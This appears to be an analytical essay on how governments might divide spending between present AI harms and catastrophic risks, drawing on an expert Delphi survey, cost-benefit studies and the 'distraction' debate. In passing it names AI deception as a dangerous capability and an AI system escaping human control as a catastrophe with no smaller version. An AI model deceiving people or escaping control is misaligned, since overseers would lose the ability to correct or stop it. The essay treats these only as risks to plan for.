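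Gradual harm from chatbots needs a different method because it has no clear starting point to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If every such case triggered an alarm, alarms would be constant. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For instance, a regulator might require a report if the share of users showing these signs rose from 0.07% to 0.1%.

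The same method could work for political persuasion, if companies measured how their chatbots' political answers and users' opinions changed over time. They would first have to agree on what to count, which they have not done even for psychological harm. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic counts conversations that could weaken a person's control over their own life, so a regulator cannot yet compare the two or set one tolerance for both.

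## Dividing effort between present harms and catastrophes

Money and staff that go to preventing an AI catastrophe are not available for the harms AI already causes. One way to divide them is to ask experts which risks are worst, as Saeri and colleagues did in their Delphi survey of 24 AI risks, from biased decisions to weapons.

### What the Delphi survey measured

The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against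 AI risks, and once assuming that both would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy.

With no new measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident.

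| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The ranking of the top two risks is uncertain. Their 95% intervals are nearly the same, and the categories overlap, since AI help with a biological weapon could belong in either.

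Each figure is an average of expert estimates, which can hide disagreement. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone answered 21.5%, or from one where four fifths answered 5% and the rest 87.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply about how likely the catastrophic level was. The figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks share causes and nobody asked the experts for the combined chance. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% only if the risks were independent.

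Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But their threshold was 800 million deaths, whereas any of ten kinds of harm could qualify on the Delphi scale, and the harm did not have to come from a single event. The scale's financial threshold was raised from $10 billion during pilot tests because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. A hazard that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without a single disaster, and some experts may have counted such totals.

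The two sets of figures need not conflict, since there could be both a 20% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths. Part of the gap may still come from who was asked. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The survey also did not cover what it would cost to reduce each risk, or whether anyone could. This matters because spending money on the worst risk does not always prevent the most harm. Suppose one hazard causes $10 billion of expected harm a year and another causes $1 billion. If $100 million would prevent either 1% of the larger harm or half of the smaller one, it would prevent $100 million of harm in the first case and $500 million in the second.

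### Measures for every size of harm and measures for the tail

Some measures reduce harm across the whole range. A security update that closes a flaw stops both a petty thief and a self-spreading program from using it. Monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material could detect an outbreak whether it began naturally, by accident or in an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which could stop an attacker whether the plan was to infect ten people or a whole country. (Screening would not stop someone who already has a dangerous organism.)

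A measure can reduce harm from attacks of every size but help much more against some than others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie examined the cost of bringing health systems worldwide up to minimum international standards. They assumed that these improvements would cut deaths from smaller biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everyone would probably design the disease to defeat medical treatment.

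Other measures matter almost only in the most extreme cases. A refuge where a few people could survive a global disaster and rebuild does nothing for victims of ordinary crime or disease, and replacing weak cryptography early doesn't stop password theft. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also suggest planning how countries could quickly devote a large share of their economies to fighting a pandemic, which only the worst outbreaks would require.

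Some measures against catastrophe are cheap. In 2017 the support unit for the treaty that bans biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had a budget of about $77 million. A government could multiply the support unit's budget many times without taking much from anything else. The hard choices are about expensive measures that would be useful only in a catastrophe.

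### An invented example

Those choices depend partly on the tail exponent, z. The earlier calculation for cyber losses showed that small events account for most of the expected loss when z is above 1, and large events do when z is below 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hazard causes 100 events a year that cost more than $1 million each, and no event can cost more than $1 trillion. A government can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. The everyday programme prevents 10% of losses from events that cost less than $1 billion, and the catastrophe programme prevents 10% of losses from events that cost more than that.

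| Tail exponent z | Yearly losses from events below $1 billion | Yearly losses from events above $1 billion | Saved by the everyday programme | Saved by the catastrophe programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $449 million | $113 million | $45 million | $11 million |
| 1.0 | $691 million | $691 million | $69 million | $69 million |
| 0.8 | $1,192 million | $4,747 million | $119 million | $475 million |

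The everyday programme saves four times as much as the catastrophe programme when z is 1.2, and a quarter as much when z is 0.8. For cyberattacks, the exponent for money lost could be above or below 1, so the record does not show which kind of programme would save more.

The ranking also depends on how well each programme works. If the catastrophe programme prevented only 2% of large losses, it would save $95 million a year when z is 0.8, less than the everyday programme. A government can learn the everyday programme's success rate from a few years of records, but it would have to estimate the catastrophe programme's rate largely from theory and exercises.

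### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing.

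They use the ordinary method by which American agencies judge safety rules. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley apply it in four steps:

1. A set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.
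2. The measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over that decade.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Several of these choices are cautious. The $7 million is the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and the calculation leaves out everyone in other countries. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and the other values are less cautious, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

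The weak step is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend as plausible but do not derive. On their figures, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. That is only about a thirtieth of the 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe per decade that they assume, based mainly on Toby Ord's estimates. But if the true risk were more than 30 times lower, even removing all of it would not justify the cost on these grounds.

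Millett and Snyder-Beattie's result for biological risk is less clear. They estimated that strengthening health systems for a century would cost about $250 billion, then calculated the cost per year of life saved separately for each kind of harm the spending would reduce.

| Harm prevented | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Attacks that kill up to ten people, once a year | $25–250 million |
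| Attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, once a century | $250,000–2.5 million |
| Extinction, counting all future generations | $0.13–1,600 |
| Extinction, discounting future benefits at 5% a year | $1,300–16 million |

Rich countries usually consider up to $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. Once future benefits are discounted, preventing extinction meets that standard only under the estimate from an informal survey of conference participants, not under those from pathogen research or the power law. In most of these comparisons, preventing extinction still costs less per year of life than preventing small attacks, but ordinary health care may be a better use of money than either.

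### When thin estimates justify almost anything

The main objection to such calculations is that almost any probability will justify the spending if the possible loss is large enough. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that extinction would mean losing 10 million billion years of life. Their $250 billion would then meet the $100,000 standard even if the chance of extinction from biological weapons were one in 40 million per century, which no evidence could distinguish from zero.

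Leaving out future generations reduces the problem but does not remove it. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a $10 billion programme passes if it has a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within a decade. Advocates of many programmes could claim such a chance, and opponents could claim with equal confidence that a programme had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by spreading dangerous knowledge. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures on their list.

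A good reply is to justify spending with events that have already happened, which requires no estimate of an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost.

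The same reasoning strengthens the case for spending on the health systems. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the World Bank expected these systems to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Preventing that many would save the United States about $32 billion a year, while the systems would cost about $2.5 billion a year worldwide. The 20% may be too optimistic, since COVID-19 did great damage in countries with advanced health systems, but the savings would still exceed the cost even if the figure were ten times too high.

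This reply does not work for a danger with no smaller version, such as an AI system that permanently escapes human control. Governments could still apply Millett and Snyder-Beattie's advice on extinction risk from biotechnology and pay for research before committing large sums. That limits how much money a bad estimate can cost them, as long as the research could change the decision.

### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

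Some critics think that talking about AI catastrophe does harm because it draws attention away from problems such as bias and loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the *Washington Post* published a similar criticism a week later.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from harms that AI causes today.

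They found little support for either premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment in a year, to $25.2 billion. Executives were already powerful, and in industries such as tobacco and energy they usually played down risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one risk always takes attention from others, since worry about one AI risk can lead people to take others seriously.

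Swoboda and colleagues' case is persuasive against the claim that distraction is large and inevitable, but weaker against a more modest version. Critics need only one of the four effects to occur, and a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that it is absent. California's later law, SB 53, does concentrate on catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning training data, which could do little to prevent a catastrophe.

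Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worrying about existential threats from AI makes people worry less about its immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

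Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that existential threats distract people from immediate harms, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not replicate it.

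The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from these results that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and worrying about two risks at once is easier than funding both from the same budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

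Funding figures would also be hard to interpret. Suppose spending on present harms rises from $50 million to $100 million while spending on catastrophe rises from $10 million to $100 million. The share for present harms falls from 83% to 50%, even though the amount doubles. Anyone who called this distraction would have to show that present harms would have received even more if nobody had talked about catastrophe.

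### How separate the two research fields are

Research on present harms is usually called AI ethics, and research on catastrophe is usually called AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations between co-authors stayed within one field. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields in the co-author network, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people.

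Safety and ethics researchers are separate, but less so than the 83.1% suggests. After the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that AI safety and AI ethics papers mostly ignore the other field. A language model scored the 3,555 papers, except for 19 with no available text, and the researchers classed 95.4% as "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper could also receive the lowest scores because the other field had nothing to do with its topic. Only 32 papers attacked the other side, while 59 tried to connect the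 two.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields both study transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so their separation makes duplicated work more likely. It does not show that one field takes money from the other. Fields with different funders might compete less than fields that share one. Some work on present harms may also reduce the risk of catastrophe, if those harms are risk factors of the kind Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

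### When measurable hazards attract the money

The opposite bias, towards frequent harms, may matter as much. An agency that rewards results may gradually abandon a rare danger, because the people running a programme can prove that it works against a frequent harm but usually not against a rare one.

Suppose one hazard causes 100 losses of $1 million a year, and another causes one loss of $10 billion a century. Each costs $100 million a year on average. Each hazard has a programme that prevents a tenth of its losses. Over ten years, the first hazard causes about 900 losses instead of 1,000, and officials would probably notice the difference. The second hazard would probably cause no losses in that time, with or without its programme, and officials would need tens of thousands of years of records to confirm a 10% improvement. When they set budgets, they would therefore have evidence that the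 first programme works but not the second, even though the two are equally valuable.

Shulman and Thornley's list may show a mild version of this pull. By their count, AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion of about $320 billion, or 3%, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the estimates they use. This split may be reasonable, since vaccines and monitoring networks are expensive and AI safety research might not be able to use $100 billion well. But a network of sensors is also much easier to budget for than research whose methods do not exist yet.

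The bias does not always favour present harms over catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a slow social change, which could distort the survey's severity ratings. Unsafe reliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. A slow loss of political independence could get too little attention both because it produces no count of incidents and because it produces no vivid disaster.

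Agencies can reduce the bias by judging tail programmes on things they can measure now. They could send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many the suppliers stop, or time a power company restarting its network in an exercise. Such tests are imperfect because a real attacker would try to avoid whatever they covered, but they would still reveal a programme that did not work at all.

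### Rules for dividing a budget

If ordinary budgeting neglects the tail, a government could reserve part of its budget for catastrophes. The main alternatives rest on different assumptions.

| Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Spend in proportion to expected harm | analysts can estimate the harm, and money works about equally well against each hazard |
| Fund everything that passes a cost-benefit test | analysts can also estimate how much each measure reduces the harm, and the budget can grow |
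| Reduce every risk that exceeds a fixed limit | analysts can tell which risks exceed it, and the reduction is worth almost any cost |
| Reserve a fixed share for catastrophes | ordinary budgeting neglects the tail by more than the chosen share is wrong |

Saeri and colleagues attribute the proportional rule to ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. The rule gives the best result if each doubling of spending on a hazard prevents the same fraction of its harm. In the invented example, it would give catastrophes 20% of the money if z were 1.2 and 80% if z were 0.8. Someone who considered both values equally likely should give catastrophes 75%, because the losses are much larger when z is 0.8.

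Shulman and Thornley prefer the cost-benefit rule, but they think governments should also fund measures such as refuges, which do little for people alive today, though only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. They think this approach would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that put future generations first, and that voters would be more likely to accept it. However, it does not protect against poorly supported estimates, because the choice of measures still depends on the same uncertain numbers.

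A fixed limit avoids comparing costs and benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi survey, calls a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks. The survey itself cites guidelines from American agencies that manage dams, which engineers can inspect and whose failure they can model. Applied to the Delphi averages, a 10% limit would require action on 18 risks at once but wouldn't set an order for tackling them.

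Reserving a share is crude, but it limits the damage from a wrong guess about the tail. If doublings of spending work as the proportional rule assumes, and the right share for catastrophes is either 20% or 80%, choosing the wrong one loses about four times as much benefit as an even split would. This is a reason not to put nearly everything on one side, but it doesn't show that half is the right share for any real hazard.

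Officials would also have to decide what qualifies for the reserve, or departments would relabel existing work to get the money. The reserve could exclude any measure whose cost is already justified by the ordinary harms it reduces. Better health systems and routine software repair would then compete for funding in the normal budget, leaving the reserve for refuges, early replacement of cryptography and research on dangers that give no smaller warnings first.
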